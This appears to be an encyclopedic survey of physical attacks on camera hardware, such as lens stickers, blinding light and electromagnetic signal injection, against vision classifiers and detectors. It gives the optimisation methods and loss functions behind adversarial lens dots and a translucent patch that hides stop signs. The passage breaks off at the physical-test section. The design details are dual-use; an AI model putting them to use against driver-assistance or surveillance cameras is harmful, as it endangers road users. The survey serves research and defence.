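# Attacks on Camera Hardware: Lens Stickers, Blinding Light and Electromagnetic Injection

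## How a camera makes an image, and where it can be attacked

Attacks on camera hardware make a machine-vision system misread a scene by interfering with the camera rather than the scene. An attacker can stick a mostly transparent film with printed marks (a lens sticker) onto the glass, shine a strong light into the lens, or use electromagnetic waves to induce false voltages in the camera's circuits and cables. The software that interprets the picture still works as designed, but the picture no longer matches the scene. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and factory barcode readers depend on such software.

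Most research on fooling vision systems in the physical world has targeted the scene rather than the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts physical attacks into scene-side attacks, such as patches on road signs; active optical attacks, which shine light into the camera while it records; and camera-side attacks, which alter the lens or add something in front of it. This scheme leaves out electromagnetic interference, which grew out of separate work on sensors of every kind, from microphones to pacemakers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) surveyed that work and noted that all publicly reported attacks of this kind had taken place in laboratories.

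### From the lens to the photodiodes

A driving camera has five main parts, according to *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025): a lens, a protective body, a mosaic of colour filters, an image sensor and an image signal processor (ISP). The ISP is the hardware that turns raw sensor values into a colour image. Suppose a car with such a camera is approaching a stop sign, and a pedestrian is waiting beside the sign.

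The lens focuses light from the sign onto the sensor. A dot printed on the lens is too close to be in focus, and it blocks only some of the light bound for any one pixel. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, found that even a small opaque dot therefore appears as a translucent blur, so an attacker who works on the lens surface cannot add fine detail to the image.

The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, usually millions of them, that turn light into electrical charge. Brighter light or a longer exposure produces more charge, up to a limit. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* that the light-sensitive material can generate only a limited number of charge carriers. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label used by several surveys in security research.) A pixel at its maximum value is saturated and records no further detail, even if the light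 gets brighter.

A photodiode measures brightness but not colour, so the sensor is covered by a repeating mosaic of filters, called the Bayer pattern, that lets only red, green or blue light through to each pixel. Half the filters are green, because human eyes are most sensitive to green, and a quarter each are red and blue. Rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red. The red face of the stop sign gives high values under the red filters and low values under the green and blue ones. The raw values aren't labelled by colour, so the processor uses each value's position in the grid to determine which filter the light passed through.

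### CCD and CMOS readout

Once the photodiodes hold their charge, the sensor measures it. The two main kinds of image sensor do this differently, which determines how precisely an attacker can interfere.

In a charge-coupled device (CCD), the charge itself travels across the chip. *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (Köhler, Baker and Martinovic, 2021) describes a common design. At the end of an exposure, all the photodiodes simultaneously pass their charge to adjacent columns of storage cells. These columns shift the charge down, row by row, into a horizontal register at the edge of the chip. The register then passes the charge, one pixel at a time, to a single unit that amplifies and measures it. Meanwhile, the photodiodes collect charge for the next frame.

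A CMOS sensor (named after the complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor process used to make it) has measuring circuitry at every pixel, so the charge barely moves. Most CMOS sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row, with each row still gathering light while the sensor reads the row before it. The top and bottom of the picture therefore show slightly different moments, which distorts moving objects. A CCD avoids this distortion by exposing the whole frame at once.

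A CCD reads out its pixels in single file along a long route, so interference can enter at many places, and a brief false voltage at the right moment can alter one chosen pixel. CMOS sensors are harder to control this precisely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, contrast the arbitrary patterns researchers have injected into CCD images with the coloured stripes typical of attacks on CMOS cameras. The most precise control shown so far is therefore over CCDs, which few road vehicles carry. Cars, phones and most security cameras now use CMOS sensors, while CCDs are still used in astronomy, microscopy, industrial automation and some military systems.

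Both designs end with an analogue-to-digital converter, which replaces each measured voltage with a whole number. In an eight-bit converter the numbers run from 0 to 255, and any voltage above the converter's input range becomes 255.

### Exposure, gain and the dark level

Automatic exposure control gives a camera's photodiodes more time in a dim scene and less in a bright one. The frame rate limits this time, so a camera that delivers 30 frames a second cannot expose each one for longer than a thirtieth of a second without slowing down. If the picture is still too dark, automatic gain control amplifies the measured signal more strongly, along with anything else that has entered it by then. Köhler and colleagues give this as one reason why CCDs are susceptible to injected voltages, which join the charge on its way to the amplifier.

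A third adjustment sets the black level. Even in complete darkness, a photodiode doesn't read exactly zero, because heat frees some charge and the circuits add noise. Many sensors therefore include optically black pixels, which are ordinary photodiodes under a cover that keeps out all light. The processor uses their readings to measure the sensor's current dark level and correct the baseline of the pixels that form the picture. Nothing in the scene can change these readings, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use that property to detect injected signals in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*.

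### From the sensor to the driving decision

The sensor then sends the digitised rows to the processor, usually over MIPI CSI-2, a standard digital link. The *MIPI CSI-2* overview from the MIPI Alliance, the industry group that writes the standard, dates the link to 2005 and calls it the world's most widely implemented camera interface. Phones need only short connections, but in cars the same protocol can run over a long-reach connection of up to 15 metres.

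*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how the link works. A short packet announces the start of a frame, long packets carry the image row by row, and another short packet marks the end. Each data channel is a pair of wires, and the receiver reads the difference between their voltages, so interference that hits both wires equally cancels out. The colours depend on the order of the rows, so if one row goes missing, the rows below it line up with the wrong part of the Bayer pattern and their colours shift.

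The processor then reconstructs the picture. It corrects the dark level and estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels, which is called demosaicing. White balance removes the colour cast caused by the filters and the lighting. Noise reduction and compression may follow. Zhang and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, this processing could not remove an attacker's additions. Demosaicing can also spread the damage, since a false value at one pixel enters the colour estimates of the pixels around it.

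The vision model comes last. In a self-driving car, it passes its results to software that plans a route and then to the units that steer and brake. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles, notes that each module relies on the output of the one before it. A missed stop sign can lead to a wrong plan and then a car that does not brake, but a map or another sensor may supply the missing sign. An experiment that tests only the vision model cannot show whether the car would brake.

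### Before and after light becomes a signal

The attacks enter this path at different points.

| Stage | Normal function | Attack that enters here | Relative to the conversion of light into charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens or protective cover | Focuses light on the sensor | Stickers, coloured patches, scratches, added optics | Before |
| Photodiodes | Turn light into charge | Strong light | Before: the interference arrives as light |
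| Analogue circuits of the sensor | Move, amplify and digitise the signal | Electromagnetic injection | After |
| Data link | Carries rows to the processor | Electromagnetic injection into the cable | After |
| Power and ground wiring | Supplies the electronics | Injection through the wiring | After |
| ISP and vision model | Build and interpret the picture | None of these attacks; earlier errors arrive here | After |

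The last column separates attacks that act before the photodiode from those that act after it. The photodiode is a transducer, a part that converts a physical quantity into an electrical one, so Köhler and colleagues call these pre-transducer and post-transducer attacks. A sticker or a strong lamp changes the light, and the sensor accurately measures the altered light. Electromagnetic injection instead adds a voltage after the photodiode, where wires and circuit tracks act as unintended antennas.

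An attacker using light needs a clear line of sight to the lens. The effect also tends to look suspicious, and a simple alarm can detect a frame that is suddenly far too bright or too dark. An attacker using electromagnetic injection can work from outside the camera's view, because electromagnetic waves can pass through many barriers.

A checksum or cryptographic signature can expose a row that changed on the data link, but not a false value that entered before digitisation, because the signature then covers the false value too. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen argue more generally that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital parts, but there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself.

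It can be hard to tell exactly where the interference in an attack entered the camera. Zhang and colleagues produced rainbow-like bands in images from a CMOS camera without any loss of data packets, and concluded that the signal had very likely acted on the sensor's pixels, before digitisation. But they inferred this location from how the image looked. Their antenna stood beside the data cable, and they left the mechanism for later study.

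Surveys also differ in which attacks they include and how they classify them. Xiao and colleagues classify blinding light as an "out-of-range" signal, meaning the right kind of input but too strong, and electromagnetic interference as a "cross-field" signal, meaning one in a physical form the sensor was not designed to measure. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude visible light aimed at a camera, reasoning that the attacker is then changing what the camera is meant to record. A lens sticker doesn't fit neatly into either scheme because it exploits no fault in the sensor.

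### One camera, every object

To hide ten stop signs with patches, an attacker must reach all ten, but a film on the camera lens lies in front of every sign the car meets. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a main reason for attacking the camera. He and colleagues add that an altered camera misleads one car wherever it goes, whereas an altered sign stays in one place and can mislead any car that passes. Altering the camera therefore suits an attacker with a particular victim in mind.

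This reach is a handicap too, because the film that covers the stop sign also covers the pedestrian, the parked van and the empty road. If it degrades all of them, the driver or a monitoring program has far more chances to notice that something is wrong. Zolfi and colleagues therefore designed their patch to hide one kind of object and disturb the others as little as possible, which is harder than causing errors at random. The marks can also reveal the attack because they stay at the same spot in the frame while the scene moves, and few things in the outside world do that.

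Researchers disagree about how noticeable a sticker is. Li and colleagues call theirs inconspicuous because its dots look like faint blurs. He and colleagues call stickers conspicuous because the pattern marks every frame and an unfamiliar film on a lens has no innocent explanation. They have a stake in the comparison, since their own attack uses scratches that pass for ordinary wear and show up in the image only under bright light. Both descriptions can be right, because a person who glances at the video may miss the dots even though a mechanic who wipes the lens will find the film.

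### The vocabulary of attacks

A classifier gives one label to the whole image, perhaps "street sign". A detector finds several objects, draws a box around each and gives each a label, such as "stop sign", "pedestrian" or "van". An attack on a detector can hide a real stop sign, create one where none stands, or change the label on the box. Detectors are generally harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

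A targeted attack tries to cause a particular wrong output, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error. The fooling rate is the share of frames or objects on which the attack has its intended effect. For example, if a sticker produces the intended "speed limit" output in 30 of the 60 frames captured as the camera approaches a stop sign, the fooling rate is 50%.

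A universal perturbation is a single alteration meant to cause errors on many different images. Li and colleagues give a definition for classifiers. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. Let $\pi$ be the alteration, chosen from the set $\Pi$ of alterations that the attacker can physically produce. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from a given label. An attack on a single image looks for the $\pi$ that makes $\ell(f(\pi(x)), y)$ as large as possible. A universal attack has to find one $\pi$ that does well on average over a whole collection $\mathcal{D}$ of images:

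$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbf{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(f(\pi(x)), y)\right]$$

For the car, $\mathcal{D}$ might hold frames of many stop signs at many distances and angles. A targeted version subtracts a second term, $\ell(f(\pi(x)), y_{\text{targ}})$, which rewards answers close to the label the attacker wants. A lens sticker has to be universal because it can't be reprinted between frames.

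The remaining terms describe what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the sticker's designer knows everything about the car's vision model and can calculate how each dot will change its output. In a black-box attack, the designer knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit images and see the outputs. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. It describes white-box tests as a way to measure a system against the worst case, so a high white-box fooling rate is a poor guide to what a stranger could do to a particular car. However, a black-box attacker can design the sticker on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the car's model.

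Research on sensors also uses "black-box" and "white-box" to describe what an attacker knows about the hardware. Xiao and colleagues class blinding light as black-box, because almost every optical sensor saturates, and electromagnetic injection as white-box, because the attacker must first learn how the specific device responds. From here on, both terms refer to knowledge of the vision model, not the hardware.

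## Printed dots on the lens that make a classifier name the wrong object

Most later work on lens stickers builds on one that Li and colleagues published in 2019, a clear film with a few coloured dots that attacks a classifier. Each sticker causes one specific error, such as making the classifier call every keyboard a "mouse", so the attack is targeted and universal across one class of object.

Li and colleagues searched for the right dots on a computer, because printing film after film would take far too long. They simulated how a dot on the lens changes a photograph. Their procedure looks for dots that mislead the classifier and adjusts the simulation to allow only dots that a printer and a lens can produce. An ordinary digital attack doesn't need this adjustment, because it can change any pixel at will.

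### Why an opaque dot becomes a faint blur

Light from each point on a distant street sign spreads across the whole front of the camera. Some of it passes through the aperture, the opening behind the front glass, and the lens focuses that light onto one pixel. At the glass, the light bound for that pixel therefore fills a beam about as wide as the aperture. A dot on the glass blocks part of the beam. The rest passes around the dot and still carries the sign's colour, so the pixel changes but doesn't go black.

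The beams for neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely at the lens. One dot therefore blocks a little of the light going to each of many pixels, which produces a wide, soft blur.

Engineers had already modeled this effect for dust. NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) describes a way to add artificial dust to clean images to test how machine-vision software copes with a dirty lens. The model darkens each pixel by the share of the beam's cross-section that the speck occupies, so a speck that fills a tenth of the beam dims the pixel by a tenth. The blur takes the shape of the aperture, typically a circle, even if the speck is ragged.

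The dust model also explains why Li and colleagues found that, below a certain size, shrinking a printed dot makes its blur fainter but not smaller. As long as the dot is narrower than the beam, the beam sets the width of the blur, and the dot's size determines only how much light it blocks. A round dot half as wide as the beam blocks about a quarter of the light, and one a quarter as wide blocks about a sixteenth, but the two blurs have roughly the same width. A darker blur requires a larger dot, and a dot wider than the beam blacks out some pixels completely. Printed dots therefore can't make small, dark, sharp marks, the kind of fine detail that digital attacks usually rely on.

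Aperture also matters, because a sticker designed for one camera would produce smaller, darker blurs on a camera with a narrower aperture. On the same lens, an f/22 opening is half as wide as an f/11 opening, so the beam has about a quarter of the area and the same speck blocks about four times the share of the light. Reg Willson of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who developed the dust model, compared simulated dust with real photographs at three settings between f/11 and f/22 and found a close resemblance.

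### Blending a dot into the picture

To simulate a dot, Li and colleagues used alpha blending, the technique by which graphics software lays a translucent layer over an image. Let $x_{i,j}$ be the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $\gamma$ be the colour of the dot and $\alpha_{i,j}$ its opacity at that pixel. The altered pixel is then a weighted average of the scene and the dot:

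$$\pi(x)_{i,j} = (1-\alpha_{i,j})\,x_{i,j} + \alpha_{i,j}\,\gamma$$

The opacity reaches its maximum, $\alpha_{\max}$, at the centre of the blur and fades smoothly to zero further out. In a colour image, the same calculation applies separately to red, green and blue.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the dot's colour value is 0.2 and the maximum opacity is 0.3. At the centre of the blur, the pixel becomes

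$$(1-0.3)\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62$$

Further out, where the opacity is 0.1, the same pixel would be 0.74, and beyond the edge of the blur it stays at 0.8. A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.1 brightens instead, to 0.13 at the centre, because the dot shifts every pixel towards its own colour.

The gap between the bright pixel and the dark one shrinks from 0.7 to 0.49, so the blur leaves 70% of the contrast. This is why a person still recognises the object easily. The outlines of the keys on a keyboard, for example, remain visible under the dots, with slightly less contrast and a tint.

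Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009) derived a similar formula for real dirt in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*. In their model, dirt dims the light from the scene and scatters extra light into the camera. The amount of extra light depends on the total light that falls on the lens from all directions, including from outside the picture, not on what lies behind the dirty spot. When they tested this with projected patterns, their prediction matched the photographs to within 0.6% on average.

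Gu and colleagues' result points to a weakness in the sticker simulation by Li and colleagues, which gave each dot a fixed colour. If printed dots scatter light as dirt does, they will look brighter when the sun shines on the lens and darker at dusk. Gu and colleagues studied thin dirt, not ink, so the size of the effect for a sticker is uncertain. It would matter most outdoors, where the lighting changes from one street to the next.

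The blending formula also works on the finished picture, whereas a real dot acts on light before the ISP processes it. Most cameras store brightness on a curve, so a pixel that loses 30% of its light typically loses only about 15% of its stored value. An opacity of 0.3 in the simulation therefore doesn't mean the dot blocks 30% of the beam. Fitting the formula to one camera's photographs hides this difference for that camera, but another camera may process images differently. According to He and colleagues, Phan and colleagues later took this into account by simulating the whole ISP when they designed their attack.

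### Matching the simulation to printed dots

If colour, width and opacity can take any value, the formula can describe blurs that no printed film would produce. An attack that relied on such blurs would work in simulation but fail on a real lens. Li and colleagues therefore photographed 50 physical dots and fitted the simulation to the photographs, so that simulated dots would spread and fade like real ones. They also included a colour transformation, because the printer, film and camera can considerably change the colour specified in the design file.

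They then limited each dot to one of 10 colours and its centre to a grid of 45 by 45 positions. The grid is coarse compared with the pixels of a photograph, but this barely weakens the attack, because the blurs are wide and a small shift hardly changes them.

These limits leave 2,025 positions and 10 colours, or 20,250 options for a single dot. A six-dot sticker could still have about $10^{23}$ designs, far too many to test.

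### Choosing the dots one at a time

Li and colleagues used a greedy search, which chooses the dots one at a time, taking the best available at each step. The program places a simulated dot on many images of the object, runs the classifier and calculates how far the answers have moved from the correct label towards the target label. It keeps the dot that does this best on average, then searches for the best second dot with the first in place, and continues until the sticker is full. Even if the program tried every colour at every position, it would need to test only about 121,500 candidates to place six dots.

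This shortcut can miss good combinations of dots. Two dots may do nothing separately but mislead the classifier together, and a greedy search would discard both. The first dot's position may also turn out to be poor after the program adds five more. A final step therefore adjusts the positions of the chosen dots, which can correct some of these early choices but is unlikely to find an entirely different arrangement.

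The search needs only images of the attacked object, and it does not reward a sticker for leaving the classification of other objects unchanged. Zolfi and colleagues added a requirement to spare other objects when they extended the idea to detectors.

### What the stickers achieved

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network assigns each picture one of 1,000 labels. They tested six and then ten simulated dots on ImageNet photographs, and also filmed real objects through printed stickers.

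People who cite the work usually quote a fooling rate of 49.6%. In the abstract, Li and colleagues write that "physically-realizable attacks" changed the label to the intended one 49.6% of the time. The figure matches a digital test rather than a test with a sticker on a camera. In the digital test, ten simulated dots made the classifier label photographs of keyboards as "mouse". The attacks were physically realizable in the sense that the simulation allowed only printable dots. The stickers that Li and colleagues put on a lens had six dots.

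The physical results come from five videos of 1,000 frames each. Between 427 and 605 frames per video received the target label, with a mean of about 52%. The figure usually quoted comes from a different experiment, but it is close to this mean and so doesn't exaggerate how well the printed stickers worked.

But the two rates don't show that printed dots work better than simulated ones. ImageNet photographs show many keyboards in many settings, while each video shows one scene, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. The 5,000 frames are therefore much closer to five trials than to 5,000. The best and worst videos differ by almost 18 percentage points, which suggests that a sixth video could easily fall outside the range.

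The practical effect of a rate of about 50% depends on how the system uses the frames. If it acts on every frame separately, one wrong label may cause trouble. If it takes the most common label over many frames, the sticker with 605 hits would usually change the result, while the one with 427 would do so only if the remaining frames were divided among several labels. Li and colleagues attacked only the classifier, so their results don't show how a complete system would behave.

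### What a clean lens or random dots would have done

Li and colleagues published no figures for a clean lens or for randomly placed dots alongside the video results. Without a clean-lens run, a reader can't tell how many of the wrong labels the sticker caused, because classifiers also make mistakes on clean images. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), for example, a ResNet-50 labeled about 76% of clean images correctly.

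The problem is worst when the target label is close to the truth. One of the five targets was "space bar", which is part of a keyboard. ResNet-50 has to choose a single label, and "space bar" is a plausible one for a picture of a keyboard. It might choose that label fairly often through a clean lens, in which case the sticker causes only some of the "space bar" results.

The missing clean-lens run matters much less for unrelated labels. A small re-implementation of Li and colleagues' attack, published on GitHub, shows why with one photograph of a street sign and the target "harvester". Before the attack, the classifier's raw score was 13.7 for "street sign" and 6.1 for "harvester". Probability grows exponentially with the raw score, so the classifier gave the correct label about 2,000 times the probability of the target. After the programmer added nine simulated dots, "harvester" came first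 with 14.1, and "street sign" dropped out of the top ten labels. A clean lens or random dots would hardly ever produce such a result by accident.

Random dots are a more serious concern for untargeted attacks, in which any mistake counts. Liu and colleagues sprayed water at random on a sheet of glass and moved the glass around in front of a camera that was filming pictures on a screen. At least one frame of a five-second video misled the classifier for 92% of the pictures in a standard test set, and for 54% and 59% of the pictures in two sets of traffic signs.

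Their measure favors the raindrops, though, because a single misclassified frame is enough for a video to count as a success. A five-second video at 30 frames a second has 150 frames. If the frames were independent, a 1.7% chance of error in each would give at least one error in 92% of the videos. Li and colleagues counted every frame and accepted only one label as a success, so their 52% rate is a much stronger result than the 92% in the raindrop test.

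In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) offer a fairer comparison of chosen and random positions. They designed a sticker to imitate raindrops and placed simulated drops on pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. One random arrangement lowered the accuracy from 100% to 97%, another unoptimised arrangement lowered it to 76%, and the arrangement from their search lowered it to 40%. Careful placement matters, but the difference between the first two results shows that a single random arrangement is a poor baseline. An experimenter would need to test many random arrangements and report the spread.

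The object also makes a large difference. With 20 simulated drops, accuracy fell to 22% for Walker hounds but only to 82% for parrots. Guesmi and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, many of which look so alike that a slight change can make the classifier mistake one for another. Targeted attacks vary widely too. In *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?*, Boloor, Wu and colleagues (2021) simulated ordinary patches in the scene for six pairings of a German shepherd, a tabby cat and a garbage truck, and success rates ranged from 6% to 60%. Five videos are too few to represent the thousands of possible pairs of objects and labels, so their average depends heavily on which pairs the researchers picked.

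### Why faint blurs can work at all

A few pale spots can make a classifier misidentify an object that remains perfectly recognisable. Liu and colleagues studied this with raindrops by mapping which parts of an image contributed most to the classifier's answer. The drops covered few pixels and left the object complete and clear, but the maps changed substantially. The researchers concluded that loss of image quality was probably not the main reason for the errors.

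Guesmi and colleagues drew similar maps for their simulated drops. A conventional patch attracts the classifier's attention, which can make the patch easier to detect. Their drops instead made the classifier ignore features it needed to identify the object. Neither team studied printed dots, which tint the picture rather than distort it as water drops do, so this is at best a plausible account of how the dots work.

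### Replications and newer models

No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the filmed experiment. Juncheng Li, the first author of the original work, advised on the GitHub version, but its programmer describes it as very limited. It attacks one image instead of a whole class of objects, leaves out the limits that keep the dots printable and never uses a camera. It confirms that coloured dots can make a classifier name the wrong object when they are added to an image in software, which most researchers probably already accepted.

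AdvRain is more a successor than a replication. On ImageNet photographs, Guesmi and colleagues' drops reduced accuracy to 37% for VGG-19, 41% for ResNet-50 and 43% for Inception v4, which shows that the weakness is not peculiar to one network. But the drops were simulated, and they blurred small, clearly bounded areas of the picture. That would be hard to do with a printed mark on the lens surface, for the same reason that a printed dot can't produce a small, sharp spot. Guesmi and colleagues warn that the effect may vary with the camera, the lens coating and the lighting, and that a misaligned sticker may fail.

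The original test was also white-box, and it used the same ResNet-50 to design the dots and to measure their effect. The greedy search needs only the classifier's scores, so an attacker could in principle run it against a model whose internals are secret, though this would take a very large number of queries. The filmed results don't show how much of the 52% would remain if the attacker had to design the sticker on a substitute model.

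Like He and colleagues, Boloor and colleagues consider a sticker easy to see. They also argued that it causes errors so indiscriminately that the camera's owner would notice the fault at once. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Li and colleagues designed each sticker for one class of object, and Boloor and colleagues did not measure its effect on other classes. A sticker designed for keyboards might or might not cause errors on street signs. Boloor and colleagues also used this criticism to introduce their own attack, a hidden filter inside the lens that they tested only in simulation.

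Vision-language models, which describe pictures or answer questions about them, now do many tasks that once needed a classifier. Researchers have begun to test them with physical attacks, but the two main comparisons concern lighting and surfaces, and neither includes a lens sticker. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports results for six such models, and *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) covers the same six with simulated wrinkles.

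The results are still a reason for caution in applying the 2019 figures to newer models. An older shadow attack lowered LLaVA-1.5's score only from 68 to 67, but the new lighting attack lowered it to 24 and the wrinkle attack to 45. The newer models therefore resist some physical attacks but not others, and only a direct test could show whether they resist printed dots. Even these six models are no longer new. LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, for example, both date from 2023.

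## A translucent patch that hides one kind of object from a detector

A car has to locate the objects around it as well as identify them, so it needs a detector rather than a classifier. Zolfi and colleagues designed a lens sticker, which they call a translucent patch and describe as the first camera-based physical attack on a detector. The patch is meant to hide every stop sign in view while the detector still finds cars, pedestrians and other objects.

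### Why a detector is harder to fool

A detector starts with thousands of possible answers, whereas a classifier gives an attacker only one to change. YOLO ("you only look once"), the family of detectors that Zolfi and colleagues mainly attacked, divides the image into a grid and proposes several boxes in every cell. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes YOLOv2 with 361 cells and five boxes in each, or 1,805 candidates. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the later YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidates for an image of 640 by 640 pixels.

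Each candidate box has an objectness score (the detector's confidence that the box contains any object) and a class score for each kind of object. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score and discards the box if the result is below a threshold. Several boxes around the same object often remain, so a final step keeps the one with the highest score and removes the others that overlap it heavily.

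These spare boxes make an object hard to hide. Suppose three boxes around a stop sign score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.4. Lowering only the best box to 0.3 achieves almost nothing, because the detector then reports the 0.7 box instead, so the attack has to push all three below 0.4. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, describe the same difficulty with Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of interest and then classifies each one. Several regions of different sizes and shapes can cover one object, and the attacker has to mislead the detector in all of them.

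The object's size and position in the frame also change as the car moves. A classifier usually receives a picture in which the object is large and central, but in a car's camera images a stop sign starts as a few pixels and later becomes a large shape near the edge of the frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on images of stop signs that another team had altered to fool a classifier. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that the other team had cropped its images closely around the sign, which would have removed most of the variation in size and angle.

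Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune, and within a year Eykholt and colleagues had made stickers for stop signs that hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 63.5% of outdoor video frames. Those stickers moved and grew with the sign in the image. A lens patch stays in the same place and at the same size, so it has to work even when none of its marks covers the sign. This is possible because YOLO uses features from much of the image to judge each box, as Lu and colleagues explain.

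### Eight ovals and a four-part loss

The patch consists of eight blurred ovals. Zolfi and colleagues simulated them with alpha blending, as Li and colleagues had done for their dots. They set the opacity at the centre of each oval to 0.4, which leaves 60% of the scene's contrast there. A program chose the position, size, slant and colour of every oval.

Zolfi and colleagues adjusted all the ovals together, whereas Li and colleagues had added their dots one at a time. Their attack is white-box, so the program can calculate how a small change to any oval would alter YOLOv5's scores. It nudges every oval in the direction that helps the attack and repeats this many times. Zolfi and colleagues also assume the attacker can reach the lens, perhaps in the supply chain.

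The program tries to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\ell = w_1\,\ell_{\text{target}} + w_2\,\ell_{\text{overlap}} + w_3\,\ell_{\text{other}} + w_4\,\ell_{\text{print}}$$

The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ add up to 1 and determine how much each part counts.

The first part, $\ell_{\text{target}}$, is the detector's confidence in a stop sign, which is the objectness score multiplied by the class score for "stop sign". If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the confidence is 0.72. Lowering both to 0.6 gives 0.36, below a threshold of 0.4, even though neither score is near zero. In preliminary experiments, Zolfi and colleagues got adequate results only when they attacked this product rather than either score alone.

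The second part, $\ell_{\text{overlap}}$, measures how well the detector's box matches the true box around the sign. It is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. For two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, the result is one third. Lowering this number pushes the detector's box off the sign, so the detector misplaces even a sign it still recognises.

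The third part protects everything else. For each other class $c$ in the image, it compares the detector's confidence with and without the patch, and then averages the differences over the $M$ classes present:

$$\ell_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c \neq \text{target}} \left|\,\text{conf}(c, \text{clean}) - \text{conf}(c, \text{patch})\,\right|$$

This part conflicts with the first, because an oval that dims a stop sign also dims a pedestrian who passes behind it. Hiding stop signs takes priority, with about three quarters of the total weight, while sparing other classes has a tenth. The fourth part, $\ell_{\text{print}}$, penalises colours that an ordinary printer can't reproduce, and has very little weight.

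### The digital test

Zolfi and colleagues collected about 1,750 street images with stop signs from three public datasets. They designed the patch using two of these datasets and tested it on the third, which contains frames from American driving videos. Besides stop signs, they counted seven other kinds of object, such as people, cars and traffic lights.

They scored the detector by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it summarises performance over all thresholds in one number between 0% and 100%.

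The patch reduced YOLOv5's AP on stop signs from 95.17% to 52.7%, and its AP on the other classes from 100% to 82.69%. Two of the datasets, including the one for testing, had labels only for traffic signs, so Zolfi and colleagues used YOLOv5's own detections on clean images as the correct answers for everything else. That is why AP on the other classes was 100% without the patch. The 82.69% measures how closely the detections with the patch matched those without it, and doesn't account for pedestrians that YOLOv5 missed on the clean images.

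The number and opacity of the ovals both made a large difference:

| Simulated patch | AP, stop signs | AP, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.17% | 100% |
| 3 ovals, opacity 0.4 | 91.15% | 95.44% |
| 5 ovals, opacity 0.4 | 77.45% | 91.72% |
| 7 ovals, opacity 0.4 | 65.01% | 83.23% |
| 8 ovals, opacity 0.4 (main result) | 52.7% | 82.69% |
| 10 ovals, opacity 0.4 | 53.11% | 77.65% |
| 15 ovals, opacity 0.4 | 47.9% | 72.49% |
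| 8 ovals, opacity 0.1 | 93.85% | 98.26% |
| 8 ovals, opacity 0.5 | 51.75% | 81.93% |
| 8 ovals, opacity 0.9 | 36.55% | 70.45% |

Three ovals are not selective, since they lower the detector's score by about 4 points on stop signs and nearly 5 on other classes. With eight ovals, the losses are 42 and 17 points. Adding seven more lowers the score by only another 5 points on stop signs but by another 10 on the other classes. Higher opacity has a similar drawback, and it also makes the ovals easier for a person to see.

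Ten ovals did slightly worse than eight on both counts. Zolfi and colleagues explain that extra ovals eventually overlap and stop helping. Chance may also have contributed, because the search starts from random ovals and they report only one result per setting. The 12-point improvement from seven ovals to eight could partly be luck for the same reason.

They then tested the same patch, still in simulation, on two detectors they hadn't used to design it. On Faster R-CNN, AP for stop signs fell from 94.31% to 54.53%, nearly as far as on YOLOv5. On YOLOv2 it fell from 81.54% to 57.36%, a little over half as far as on YOLOv5. AP for other classes fell by about 8 points on Faster R-CNN and 4 on YOLOv2. An attacker may therefore be able to design a patch on a public detector and use it against another. But all three detectors were trained on the same image collection, MS-COCO, and a carmaker's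 detector may have been trained on different images. Zolfi and colleagues also didn't report how a random patch affected the other two detectors, so it is unclear how much of the drop any eight ovals would have caused.

### The physical test

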